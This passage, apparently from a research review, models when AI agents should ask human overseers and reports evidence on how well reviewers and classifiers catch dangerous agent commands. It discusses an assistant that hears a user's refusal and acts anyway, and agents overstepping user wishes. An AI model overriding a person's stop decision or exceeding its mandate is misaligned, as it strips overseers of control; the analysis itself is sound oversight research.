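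The model includes four losses. Each unfinished task incurs a loss every period, which is larger for urgent tasks, and each search incurs another. Submitting a question incurs a third loss, which represents the interruption, and answering it incurs a fourth, which represents the manager's time. A withdrawn question incurs only the submission loss. The losses from submitting and answering correspond roughly to the cost of asking and the cost of oversight, but delay causes a separate loss that depends on how busy the manager is.

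The agents in this model cannot guess, so always acting is not an option. The model gives the most efficient way to get a piece of information, but doesn't cover whether the task could have gone ahead without it.

### Searching before and after asking

Take a single agent that has nothing left to do except find the missing information. Suppose there is a 60% chance that it is in the records, and that each search finds it half the time if it is there. Every failed search makes it less likely that the next one will succeed. If p is the probability that the information is in the records and α the probability that a search then finds it, the chance of success after k failures is

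pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ).

Suppose the loss is 1 for each period of delay, 1 for each answer from the manager and 0.1 for each search, and the manager is available half the time. If the agent has already asked and the manager is busy, a successful search avoids an expected loss of 3, made up of 1 for the answer and 2 for the expected wait of two periods.

| Failed searches so far | Chance that the next one succeeds | Expected saving from it |
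|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.90 |
| 1 | 21% | 0.64 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 8% | 0.24 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 2% | 0.07 |

The agent should keep searching until it has failed five times, when the expected saving falls below the 0.1 charge for a search. This limit applies only after it has asked. How many failures it should accept before asking depends on the fee for submitting a question. It should ask at once if the fee is 1.5 or less, after one failure if the fee is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy for such an agent always has two such limits. Either can be the higher one, because only a search made before asking can save the submission fee.

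Having other useful work to do can be a reason for an agent to ask sooner rather than later. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the information is in the records, a single search shows whether it is, the submission fee is 1, and the other charges are as before. The expected total costs are as follows.

| The agent has | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

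An agent with no other work should search the records before asking the manager. An agent with other work should ask first, because if the manager is free, the agent can do that work while she answers and finish in one period. If it searched first, the other work would have to wait until the next period even if the search succeeded. Asking before searching raises the chance that the manager has to answer from 50% to 75%.

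This also depends on the agent being able to withdraw its question. If it had to stop searching once it had asked, asking first would cost 4.00, and it should search first instead. Letting agents withdraw questions can therefore lower the total cost while giving the manager more questions to answer. In further calculations with repeated searches, Wang and colleagues found that withdrawal lowered the cost in every setting and increased the number of answers in 19% to 40% of settings. An interface designer trying to minimize questions might therefore remove the withdrawal option even though it lowers the total cost.

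### Why agents cannot rank their own questions

Wang and colleagues prove that, with several agents, no score based on a task's urgency and a search's chance of success is always optimal for choosing which question the manager should answer first. Answering the question with the highest score would be the simplest arrangement. In their example, the manager is always available, each question costs 0.10, and a single search, which costs 0.01, shows whether the information is in the records.

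| Purchase | Loss per period of delay | Chance that a search succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, the manager should answer A first while B's agent searches, for an expected cost of 6.10 compared with 6.135 if she answers B first. If C is waiting too, she should answer B first, for an expected cost of 7.36 instead of 7.65. Answering A first would probably leave both B and C needing her, so one of them would have to wait for a third period. If she answers B first, A's agent will probably find its own answer, and she can turn to C next. A score based on each task alone would put A and B in the same order both times, because nothing about either task has changed.

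When several agents share a manager, the cost of asking therefore varies, because it includes the delay to the other agents in the queue. Wang and colleagues estimate this by calculating, for each pair of tasks, how much more the two cost when they share a manager than when each has its own. If neither task has other work to do or any chance of being helped by searching, the difference is the smaller of the two losses per period multiplied by the expected wait for the manager. With losses of 4 and 1 and a manager who is available half the time, the expected wait is two periods and the difference is 1 × 2 = 2. Their policy adds these differences for all pairs to the costs of the separate tasks, and in each period chooses the plan with the lowest estimated total.

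In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the policy's cost was on average within 0.07% of the optimum. Compared with agents always asking, its cost was 18.2% lower when the manager took the most urgent question first and 30.6% lower when the manager answered in random order. It was 28.7% lower than when each agent finished its other work, searched once and then asked.

These three rules are crude, and most of the savings come from deciding sensibly when to search and when to ask. The average saving was only 1.1% compared with a policy that makes this decision well for each agent but ignores the queue. In a separate simulation, the saving grew with the number of agents, from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

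Wang and colleagues also tried the policies with agents based on a language model, which chose suppliers while a script played the manager. When the manager was available a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, accounting for the queue saved 11.2% on average, though results varied widely across the ten sets of tasks. In that setting, a search cost 1.5 and succeeded 24% of the time. It would save an agent waiting alone an expected 0.24 × (0.5 + 4) = 1.08, which is less than the search cost. When other agents were also waiting, searching became worthwhile because a successful search freed the manager for one of them. When the manager was always available and searches were expensive, the agents asked about everything straight away under both policies, so accounting for the queue saved nothing.

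The calculations assume that the manager's answers are always right and that she is equally likely to be available in every period. People more often deal with several requests in a row, which would favour having questions ready when she arrives. The policy also needs a good estimate of how often she is available. When Wang and colleagues set the estimate 0.2 too low, the policy that ignored the queue did slightly better on average.

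## What the human's corrections are worth

In a single round, only a better decision can make up for the burden of asking and overseeing. The size of the improvement depends on what the human orders, how often she is right, and whether she makes her mistakes on proposals that matter.

### Stopping a proposal or replacing it

In Tong's model, the correction gain D is −f when the human stops a proposal worth f and f_e − f when she replaces it with an action worth f_e.

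Suppose the warehouse operator who minds the harm can also order a slow grasp, worth +200 on a sound bracket and −200 on a bad one. (Tong's example has no slow grasp.)

| Her order | D if the bracket is sound (proposal worth +430) | D if the bracket is bad (proposal worth −840) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the fast grasp | 0 | 0 |
| Stop | −430 | +840 |
| Slow grasp | −230 | +640 |

If the operator puts the probability of a bad bracket at 0.30, she should order the slow grasp, which has an expected payoff of 0.7 × 200 − 0.3 × 200 = 80, compared with 49 for the fast one. Her order is right even though it makes things worse 70% of the time, so counting how often a person's corrections helped is a poor way to judge their worth.

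Tong's operator picks the order that is best given her beliefs and can always keep the proposal, so she never expects to lose by correcting it. Real overseers can misjudge a case badly enough to do harm on average, and ordering a substitute action gives them more ways to do so than ordering a stop. Suppose the operator realises that the bracket is bad but tells the robot to pull out a lower box instead, for a payoff of −1,000. D is then −160.

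Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, measured such substitutions. Google's medical system g-AMIE interviewed actors playing patients in 60 scenarios, then drafted a diagnosis and treatment plan for an experienced physician to edit and approve. Independent physicians rated the diagnoses before and after editing. The edits improved the diagnosis in 4 scenarios, worsened it in 13 and made no difference in 43. When the same group of overseers edited drafts by early-career physicians, they improved 20% of the diagnoses, perhaps because those drafts left more to correct.

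These counts don't show how much each edit mattered, and one corrected diagnosis could outweigh several small losses. They also leave out other parts of the note, such as the instructions overseers often added to escalate the patient's care, which could be valuable even if the diagnosis stayed the same. The overseers were new to this way of working, and Vedadi and colleagues think the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

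### An error-prone human in the Off-Switch Game

In the Off-Switch Game, a robot with a perfectly rational overseer never loses by asking, as long as asking is free. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analyse overseers who make mistakes, such as a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. The car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler does not, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

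Let π(U) be the probability that the human lets through a proposal worth U. For a rational human, this is 1 when U is zero or more and 0 when it is negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replace the sudden jump with a smooth curve,

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)).

The human is almost always right when a lot is at stake, but she is close to guessing when U is small compared with β. She makes more mistakes when β is larger.

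Suppose the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Asking has an expected payoff of E[U · π(U)], which a standard identity for normal distributions splits into μ · E[π(U)] + σ² · E[π′(U)], where π′ is the slope of the curve. Subtracting the payoff of the robot's best alternative gives

advantage of asking = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C).

Here C is the event that the human overrules the robot's own choice. The second term is what her overruling would lose if it had nothing to do with U. The first term is what the pair gain because she is more likely to allow a proposal when it is better. If she tended to stop good proposals and allow bad ones, the slope would be negative on average and the robot should never ask.

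The formula also holds for other smooth curves. The arithmetic is easiest when the human misjudges each proposal's value by a normally distributed error and allows the proposal if it looks positive to her. The next table shows the advantage of asking when μ is +10.

| Robot's uncertainty (σ) | Human makes no errors | Her error has standard deviation 10 | Her error has standard deviation 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
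| 5 | +0.04 | −1.26 | −2.71 |
| 10 | +0.83 | −0.20 | −1.66 |
| 20 | +3.96 | +3.18 | +1.68 |

In the middle cell, the human overrules the robot 24% of the time. Overruling at random that often would lose 2.40, but her decisions are correlated with U, which recovers 2.20. Asking her therefore loses 0.20 overall, so the robot should act without asking. A robot with twice the uncertainty should ask her, even if her errors are also twice as large. A robot that is certain of U can only lose by asking, unless the human is perfectly rational.

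The baseline is again the better of acting and switching off. When μ is positive, acting is better, so the table also gives the gain over always acting.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human errs mainly on proposals that hardly matter, so most of the errors do little harm. A tired reviewer might instead make a serious mistake, such as approving a command that wipes a database.

### Two objections to guaranteed deference

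*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that an AI that is uncertain about human preferences might still not defer, partly because it might not value learning. Some decision rules give extra weight to the worst outcomes or replace single probabilities with ranges, and an agent that follows them may turn down free information because it could be misleading. Good's theorem on the value of free information also requires the agent to be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Exact updating is too hard to compute in general, and a sophisticated AI would know that its updating might fail.

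This objection is weak if the AI has to carry out the human's decision and she makes no mistakes. Asking is then at least as good as acting or switching off in every possible case. The AI doesn't have to update its beliefs, and even an extremely cautious AI has no reason to prefer an option that never turns out better. The objection matters when the AI hears the human's answer and then makes the final decision itself. Neth acknowledges in a note that the two objections apply to different versions of the game.

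The other objection is that the human's answer may not reflect what she wants. She might misspeak, lie or deceive herself, or the AI might mishear her. In Neth's example, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to +90. Booking has an expected payoff of 40. If Alice always answers correctly, deferring to her is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, it is worth

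0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

When ε is above about 1.2%, this is less than 40, so Rob should book without asking. Neth points out that the same can happen at any error rate above zero if Rob is confident enough.

The arithmetic is right, but the 1.2% threshold assumes that Alice is as likely to turn down a hotel worth 90 to her as one worth 1. If she instead misjudges the value by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10, she gives the wrong answer about 7% of the time. Deferring is still worth about 40.1, because most of her mistakes concern hotels whose value to her is close to zero. Her error rate can reach about 8% before Rob does better by booking without asking.

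Neth also distinguishes deferring from listening. At an error rate of 2%, the probability that Alice dislikes the hotel when she refuses it is about 84%. But she would lose little from a bad booking and gain a lot from a good one, so booking still has an expected payoff of about +2.8. If Rob is free to choose, he listens to her refusal and books anyway. Good's theorem holds, since listening never lowers his expected payoff, but it doesn't protect Alice's ability to stop him.

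Rob may be right to ignore her if his beliefs are accurate, but Neth argues that the Off-Switch Game was supposed to spare designers from having to get those beliefs exactly right. Suppose the hotel's value is actually between −40 and +60, but Rob believes it is between −10 and +90. With an error rate of 2%, deferring would be worth about 17.5 and booking is worth 10, so he loses about 7.5 by being overconfident. If he makes the opposite mistake and asks when he should have booked, he loses only about 0.3. When asking is free and designers are unsure of the AI's beliefs, they have good reason to make it ask too often, even though no theorem guarantees that it will.

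### A warehouse operator who misses some harms

The warehouse robot's gain of 96 depends on the operator stopping every dangerous grasp she hears about, if she minds the harm. As an illustration, suppose she stops only a fraction r of them. Tong's formula becomes

gain = q · [b · (r · |f_1H| − c_ov) − c_ask].

With Tong's numbers, the gain is 126r − 30, which is positive when r is above about 0.24. The calculation is the same as for a workforce in which only some operators treat the question as evidence.

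| Share of dangerous grasps she stops (r) | Gain with free oversight | Gain with a cost of oversight of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +96 | +90 |
| 50% | +33 | +27 |
| 24% | 0 | −6 |
| 10% | −17 | −23 |

An operator can miss three-quarters of the dangerous grasps and still be worth asking, because stopping one saves 840 and asking loses 100. If she stops only 10% of them, the gain from asking is −17, so the robot should act without asking. That raises the gain to 0 but doesn't make the bad brackets any safer.

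These figures include no false stops, because the robot asks only about bad brackets. Suppose it also asks about a fraction x of the sound ones, and the operator who minds stops a fraction s of those grasps. The gain then falls by

(1 − q) · x · [b · (s · f_1L + c_ov) + c_ask].

If x is 10% and oversight is free, this equals 7 + 15s. For an operator who stops half the dangerous grasps and 5% of the safe ones, the gain falls from 33 to about 25, and nearly all the drop comes from the extra questions.

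False stops matter much more if the robot asks about everything and harm is rare. If 1% of brackets are bad, catching half of the dangerous grasps gains 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 840 = 2.1 per proposal. Stopping 1% of the safe ones loses 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.01 × 430, which is also about 2.1. An overseer who does well in a test with many planted dangers could therefore add nothing in ordinary use.

In Yan's experiment with people supervising a simulated agent, participants who approved or refused every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and 5.9% of those the task required. On average, each participant blocked about 4.2 of the 7 overreaching actions and 0.6 of the 11 required ones. But 39% of the actions were overreaching. If only 1% were, and people blocked each kind at the same rate, 1,000 actions would lead to about 6 correct stops and 58 false ones.

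In another group, a model let some actions through automatically and asked the participant about the rest. On average, each participant stopped about 3.8 overreaching actions and 0.3 required ones, with 10 prompts instead of 18. They stopped slightly fewer overreaching actions than the participants who got 18 prompts, but also fewer required ones.

The catch rate also varies widely between actions. Among participants who decided on everything, 79% refused to let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12% refused to let it phone the airport to confirm a flight. Neither action was part of the task. Many people would probably be glad of the phone call, so approving it need not be a mistake. For them, stopping the call would have a negative correction gain.

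### How many dangerous commands reviewers stop

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large test of reviewers for coding agents. In auto mode, a classifier based on a language model replaces the user's approval and blocks actions it classifies as too risky. Anthropic wanted to know whether the classifier was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts.

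A coding study in a specially built environment used 1,053 paid testers recruited through a research vendor. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
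|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked it** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Classifier allowed it** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier stopped 89%. If the warehouse operator had the testers' catch rate, the gain from asking her would fall to about −13. Asking her would be worthwhile only if the cost of a question fell from 100 to below 57, or if the harm rose from 840 to above 1,470.

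The bottom row, which covers the commands the classifier allowed, is more relevant to a company that already has a classifier and is considering adding human review. The testers stopped only 6 of those 116 commands, or about 5%. Sending the testers every command would have raised the combined catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. In the warehouse, this drop would lower the gain from about −9 to about −24. Anthropic does not report whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point in the session, so part of the decline could come from differences between the testers who reached 50 prompts and those who did not.

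The decline fits the warning about routine approvals in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, though that paper's results come from modelling, not from a study of people. Anthropic's two rates show how much fading attention could matter. Suppose an agent tries five dangerous commands a day. If it asks for approval of 20 commands, including four of the dangerous ones, a reviewer who catches 17% of the dangerous commands she sees stops about 0.7 a day. If it asks for approval of 500, including all five, most of the five arrive after her attention has faded, and she stops about 0.3.

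The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than someone whose files were at risk. Anthropic gives no false-stop rate for them, so the full value of their corrections can't be calculated. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could easily be half or nearly twice that.

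Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded them and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

The company has a commercial interest in these results. It was making auto mode the default on most of its plans, and it promotes the longer unattended sessions that the mode allows. But it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and it concedes in the earlier post that switching to the classifier is arguably worse for anyone who checks every action carefully. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post named after the announcement, agrees that the classifier is better than constant requests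 for approval, but notes that it still misses 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison also asks for more independent confirmation of the company's separate claim that the mode resists malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click without reading. The experiment with planted commands supports that view, but the approval rate alone does not. For example, three people might each receive 1,000 prompts, 30 of them dangerous.

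| Reviewer | Dangerous commands stopped | Harmless commands stopped | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 30 | 0 | 97% |
| Sometimes right | 15 | 15 | 97% |
| Refuses 3% at random | 1 | 29 | 97% |

The approval rate depends on the catch rate, the false-stop rate and the share of proposals that are dangerous, so it isn't enough to work out any one of them. If very few proposals are dangerous, even an ideal reviewer approves nearly everything, but she may still be worth having. If the loss from a dangerous command is 10,000 times the loss from having her read one prompt, and she stops one such command in every 1,000 prompts, she prevents ten times as much loss as her reading causes.

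A low approval rate is equally hard to interpret. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they don't approve everything out of habit. But a user may reject a plan because she prefers another approach, and the value of that correction depends on how the replacement turns out.

Accident reports have the opposite bias, because they leave out the dangers that people stopped. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that user review contributed to 105 of its 290 reports, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent run without asking. These reports show ways that review fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails.

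In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. 64% said they often did so for at least one kind. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files, at 21%, and highest for using the internet or outside services, at 36%, so the developers seem to pay some attention to what is at stake.

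Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote were not much more careful when approving actions. Of these developers, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Developers who inspected the line-by-line changes were more careful about four kinds of action, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a list of these changes gives people something concrete to check.

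Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the other developers. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. This may be because developers who know of such problems watch the agent as it works and interrupt it when something looks wrong, instead of reading each request.

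The survey relies on self-reports from volunteers and did not measure whether anyone approved something harmful. Wu and colleagues note that approving a familiar or low-risk action without close review can be reasonable. In the model's terms, a developer who does this may have correctly judged that the expected correction gain is smaller than the cost of oversight.

### Referring cases to specialists

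Breast screening shows more clearly what corrections gain and lose, because doctors eventually find out which women had cancer. In Britain, two people normally read each mammogram, and in some cases others then arbitrate, deciding whether to recall the woman for further tests. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used past records of 45,602 women to test what would happen if Google's AI replaced the second reader. Twenty-two specialists, working in pairs, arbitrated the cases that needed it.

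| | Cancers recalled, before arbitration | Cancers recalled, after arbitration | Healthy women correctly not recalled, before | Healthy women correctly not recalled, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human readers | 55.7% | 48.0% | 91.3% | 96.5% |
| One human reader and the AI | 65.4% | 49.2% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

The "before" figures count a woman as recalled if either reader wanted to recall her, so they do not describe the AI working alone. The percentages for cancer are low because they include cancers that appeared up to 39 months later, many of which the original readers could not have been expected to see.

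With the AI as second reader, arbitration spared about 3,900 healthy women an unnecessary recall, but it also cancelled the recall of about 117 women with cancer. The corrections were therefore worthwhile if losing one chance of an earlier diagnosis is less bad than 33 unnecessary recalls. With two human readers, arbitration prevented about 42 unnecessary recalls for each woman with cancer whose recall it cancelled.

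The arbitrators overruled the AI in 93 cases where it had correctly recommended recalling a woman with cancer. Screening had originally found 13 of these cancers, 28 had appeared between screening rounds, and 52 were found at the next round. In 36 of the 84 cases where the cancer's position was known, the AI had marked the wrong place, so further tests might have missed the cancer even if the woman had been recalled. Warren and colleagues suggest that better explanations of the AI's findings could help arbitrators keep more of the correct recalls.

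Even after these losses, one person and the AI together did about as well as two people. Warren and colleagues estimate that this pairing would reduce total reading time by 40%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. The study did not affect any patient's care, and several of its authors work for Google.

The result may differ elsewhere. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research from 2015 to 2025, finds that AI's accuracy varied widely between settings and recommends that each screening programme test a system locally. It concludes that the evidence supports AI as a second reader but not as a replacement for the radiologist. No trial had yet reported whether AI reduces deaths or the number of cancers that appear between screenings.

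Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, compared ways of dividing work between people and an AI in a fact-checking experiment. The best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the uncertain ones, along with its predictions. Showing people the predictions added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases this way. People gave the predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, and they put in less effort when the AI appeared confident.

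## Repeated decisions and lasting consequences

Every gain calculated so far covers a single proposal. When the same human and AI work together for weeks, a question can be worthwhile even if it doesn't help with the current proposal, because it changes what the human believes next time. Actions can also have lasting effects, so a correction that looks wasteful at first may leave the AI in a much better position later.

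Tong models the effect on beliefs. The human's values and the quality of the AI's proposal stay the same in every round, and both sides update their beliefs from what they see. If the human stops the AI, it is stopped for only that round. Overman and Bayati model the effect on later situations, but neither side in their game has private information. Tong lists a model with both effects as an open problem.

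### Learning from bad outcomes

An operator who judges by her prior alone allows avoidable harm as long as she puts its probability at or below q*, which is about 0.34 in the warehouse. But seeing the harm raises her estimate for the next round. Once her estimate passes q*, she will stop whatever the robot asks about, so asking becomes worthwhile.

Suppose a faulty proposal causes an incident in 30% of rounds and a sound one in 10%. If an incident is worth −5,285 to the operator and a quiet round +1,065, faulty and sound proposals have average payoffs of −840 and +430, as in the warehouse, so the threshold is the same. By Bayes' rule, each incident multiplies her odds of a fault by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each quiet round multiplies them by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. She starts at a probability of 0.10, which is odds of 0.11, and crosses the threshold when her odds pass about 0.52.

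Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so we can treat her belief as a walk along a line. Three quantities matter:

- L is the distance she has to cover, ln(0.52) − ln(0.11), or about 1.53.
- η is her average progress per round if the proposal is faulty, 0.3 × ln 3 + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9), or about 0.154. Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of outcomes.
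- M is the largest step she can take towards the threshold in one round, ln 3, or about 1.10.

Tong's Proposition 3 gives the bounds

L/η ≤ expected number of rounds ≤ (L + M)/η.

When she crosses the threshold, she has covered L plus some overshoot, which cannot exceed the size of her last step. By Wald's identity, the expected distance covered equals the expected number of rounds multiplied by η. Dividing by η gives lower and upper bounds on the expected number of rounds, which here are about 10 and 17. An exact calculation gives an average of about 13. Half of such operators would cross within 8 rounds, but about one in six would need more than 20.

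The next table applies the bounds to other incident rates, with the same prior and threshold.

| Incident rate if faulty | Incident rate if sound | Expected rounds | Expected incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| 30% | 10% | 10 to 17 | 3 to 5 |
| 30% | 20% | 54 to 69 | 16 to 21 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 109 to 273 | 1 to 3 |

The operator needs the most incidents to learn in the third row, where a faulty proposal looks much like a sound one and she changes her mind only after 16 or more. In the last row she needs only one to three, but that helps little if a single incident is a disaster.

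The bounds don't apply to the warehouse grasp itself, because the stack never topples when the bracket is sound, so one toppled stack proves the bracket is bad. At a prior of 0.30, a single grasp on a bad bracket is always enough. With probability 0.9 the stack topples or the item drops, and either outcome proves the bracket is bad. Otherwise she sees a normal pick, which is twice as likely with a bad bracket as with a sound one, and her estimate rises to 0.46. Even so, that grasp has an expected payoff of −840 if she minds the harm. She also learns nothing from a grasp she stops, because it has no outcome.

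People may learn more slowly than Bayes' rule implies. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed an experiment first reported in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026). In 7,200 trials, 240 people decided whether to rely on an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each trial they found out whether the AI had been right, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right in future.

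In 67.3% of trials, people didn't change their rating of the AI's accuracy. Across all trials, ratings moved on average about half as far as a Bayesian benchmark, but when they did move, they moved about 95% as far. People who never changed a rating in 30 trials ended up an average of 30 points from the AI's true accuracy, compared with 21 for the others. Biswas and colleagues caution that people may have changed their minds slightly without changing their rating, because they round their answers.

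If the operator in the 10-to-17-round example updated her log-odds half as much after every outcome, the bounds would rise to about 20 and 27 rounds. If she ignored two-thirds of outcomes at random and updated fully on the rest, the bounds would be about 30 and 51 rounds. Participants were more likely to change their rating after a surprising result, so an operator would probably learn faster from a dramatic accident than from a string of minor ones.

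### Asking before the human will act on the question

The robot can also change the operator's belief by asking. In Tong's Proposition 4, the operator knows that the robot asks only when the bracket is bad. She has already decided to let the current grasp pass, so the question has no immediate effect. By the next round, she has worked out that the bracket must be bad, and if she minds the harm, she stops every grasp the robot asks about from then on.

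Asking in the opening round therefore loses c_ask. In each later round, it gains b(|f_1H| − c_ov) − c_ask on average, which is 320 in the warehouse. Payoffs also count for less the later they arrive. The discount factor γ is the weight on each round relative to the one before, and one can also read it as the chance that there will be another round. Adding everything up, a robot that asks in every round gains the following over one that acts forever:

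−c_ask + γ/(1 − γ) · [b(|f_1H| − c_ov) − c_ask] = [γb(|f_1H| − c_ov) − c_ask] / (1 − γ).

With γ at 0.9, this is (0.9 × 0.5 × 840 − 100)/0.1 = 2,780. The gain is positive when b exceeds

b** = c_ask / [γ(|f_1H| − c_ov)] = b*/γ,

which is about 0.13, compared with 0.12 for a single round. The threshold is higher because the robot has to pay for its question a round before the benefits begin.

The gain of 2,780 applies only if the bracket is bad. Before the robot has looked, the expected gain is 0.30 × 2,780 = 834. If the operator understood the question as soon as it arrived, the gain with a bad bracket would be 320/0.1 = 3,200. Her delay therefore reduces the gain by 420, the expected harm from one bad grasp.

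Tong measures this gain only against acting forever, and does not compare it with letting the operator learn from outcomes and then starting to ask. We can make that comparison using the numbers above. If the operator needs τ rounds of bad outcomes before she will respond, a robot that waits until then to ask gains 3,200 × E[γ^τ] over acting forever.

| | Gain from asking at once | Gain from waiting, then asking |
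|---|---|---|
| Warehouse grasp (one round is enough) | 2,780 | 2,880 |
| Incident rates of 30% and 10%, prior of 0.10 | 2,780 | about 1,350 |

In the warehouse, asking the overseer at the start wastes 100, because the first grasp goes ahead either way and its outcome changes her mind just as quickly as asking would. When she learns slowly, asking at once is worth about twice as much as waiting.

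Both policies in the table are wasteful in another way, because the robot keeps asking operators who don't mind the harm. If it asks from the start, it can learn from an operator's response in the second round whether she minds. If it then stopped asking the operators who don't mind from the third round on, the gain would rise from 2,780 to 3,185. If operators who do mind could also give a standing order against the grasp, the robot wouldn't have to ask them either, and the gain would reach 3,590. Tong acknowledges that the policy in Proposition 4 is deliberately suboptimal, and the best policy for repeated rounds remains unknown.

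### Does asking change how people treat a robot later?

An earlier experiment provides some evidence that it does. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) had people supervise a simulated robot that collected objects from grocery shelves. The robot could try to pick up an object or ask the supervisor to do it by remote control. Unlike Tong's operator, the supervisor could also interrupt without being asked. The robot succeeded in 97% of attempts at easy objects and 75% of attempts at objects behind obstacles.

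Mangalindan and colleagues estimated a model from the behaviour of 33 people over 71 trials each, in which each supervisor's trust in the robot is either high or low. Supervisors with high trust let the robot carry on with hard objects 94% of the time, and those with low trust 43%. When the robot asked for help with a hard object, low trust became high with probability 0.13, but the standard error is 0.17, so the true effect could be zero. The probability was 0.64 after a successful attempt at a hard object. Asking about an easy object had no effect on trust.

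They then computed the best policy for a scoring system that gave 3 points for each success by the robot alone, 1 for asking, 0 for an interruption and −4 for a failure. Under this policy, the robot never asks about easy objects, and asks about hard ones when the probability that the supervisor's trust is high falls below 0.73. In a second experiment, 18 people worked with this robot and with one that never asked. The median score was 84 with the robot that sometimes asked and 69 with the one that always acted. Participants also rated the robot that asked as more trustworthy, at 50.7 compared with 44.9.

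It is less clear that the robot did better because its questions built trust. An attempt at a hard object that the supervisor allows is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average. Allowing for the chance that she interrupts, trying is worth 1.18 points if her trust is high and 0.54 if it is low, while asking is worth 1 either way. A robot that maximized its expected points on the current object alone would therefore ask when the probability of high trust was below 0.73, the same threshold that Mangalindan and colleagues found. Most of the benefit may have come from asking people who would otherwise have interrupted.

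Tong's mechanism relies on questions making the operator more suspicious. Greater trust in the robot could also counteract this effect, because an operator who trusts the robot more because it seems careful may examine its next proposal less closely.

### When a correction changes what comes next

Suppose a robot has three items to pick from the same rack. A fast grasp is worth 10 but has a 20% chance of weakening the rack, and every pick from a weakened rack is worth −20. If the robot asks, the operator orders a slow grasp, which leaves the rack as it was and is worth 3 after deductions for asking and oversight.

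If we count only the current pick, asking always loses 7. Over all three picks, always acting has an expected payoff of 13.2, while asking about the first two and acting on the third has a payoff of 3 + 3 + 10 = 16. The gain is 2.8, but we can't tell from this total which of the questions was worthwhile.

We can compare two policies using the *performance difference lemma*, which *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) traces to Howard in 1960 and to Kakade and Langford in 2002. Let σ be the baseline policy, here always acting, and π the policy we want to compare with it. V^σ(s) is the expected total payoff from situation s onwards under the baseline. Q^σ(s, a) is the expected total if the robot takes action a once in s and then follows the baseline. The difference, A^σ(s, a) = Q^σ(s, a) − V^σ(s), is the *advantage* of taking action a once instead of following the baseline throughout.

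| Pick (rack still sound) | Always acting from here on | Asking once, then always acting | Advantage of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 13.2 | 3 + 14 = 17 | +3.8 |
| Second | 14 | 3 + 10 = 13 | −1 |

The robot acts on the third pick under both policies, so that pick adds nothing to the gain. The two advantages add up to the whole gain of 2.8. The robot should therefore ask only about the first pick, when two more picks depend on the rack. This gives a gain of 3.8.

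For a policy that goes on indefinitely, with discount factor γ, the lemma is

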